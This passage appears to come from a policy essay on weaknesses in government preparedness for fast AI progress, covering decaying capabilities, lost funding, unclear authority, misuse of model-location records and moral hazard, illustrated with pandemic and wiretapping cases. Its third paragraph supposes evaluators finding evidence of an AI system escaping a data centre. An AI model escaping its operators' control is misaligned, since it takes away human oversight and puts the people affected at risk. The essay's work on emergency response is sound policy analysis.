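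Abilities decay when nobody uses them. In the spring of 2020, more than 2,000 ventilators in the American emergency stockpile were unavailable because a maintenance contract had lapsed the previous year. The US government had paid Emergent BioSolutions since 2012 to keep vaccine factories ready for a pandemic, but in 2021 the company's Baltimore plant contaminated ingredients for about 15 million doses. Silicon Valley Bank discovered in its last two days that it couldn't move its collateral in time. Abilities prepared for an AI takeoff may decay even faster, because a record of where AI systems run can be out of date within months.

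Funding also disappears when there is no emergency. The team that Kulveit and Leech proposed never started because a promised grant from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt, did not arrive and other funders declined to replace it. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, despite the technology's success in the pandemic. Using an ability regularly on small problems can protect it better than a promise of funding. A response team that investigates minor AI incidents every month stays in practice and gives its funders visible results.

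An ability is also useless if nobody has the authority to use it. In early 2020, a research project in Seattle had thousands of nasal swabs from people with flu symptoms, and its laboratory could test them for the new coronavirus. Officials refused permission, partly because the laboratory wasn't certified for clinical work. The researchers began testing anyway on 25 February and soon found the virus in a local teenager who hadn't recently travelled. AI evaluators could face the same problem if they find evidence of an escape but a confidentiality agreement stops them from warning the data centre involved. Agreements should therefore specify whom evaluators may warn in an emergency and what they may disclose.

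Someone may also use an ability for a purpose its builders didn't intend. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly activated wiretapping functions built into the equipment of Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. A record of where the most capable models run would be valuable to thieves, and a government could use it to harass companies it disliked. Regulators could reduce the danger by dividing the record among several agencies and logging every search, but investigators would then need longer to use it in an emergency.

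Good preparation may also encourage people to take more risks. CNAS presents preparedness partly as a way to keep AI development moving, since a badly handled disaster could cause a public backlash. If this works, companies may develop AI faster because governments look ready, which would shorten some of the windows the new abilities were meant to cover. Governments can limit this by testing the abilities in unannounced drills and publishing the failures, so that companies don't count on a response that wouldn't arrive in time.
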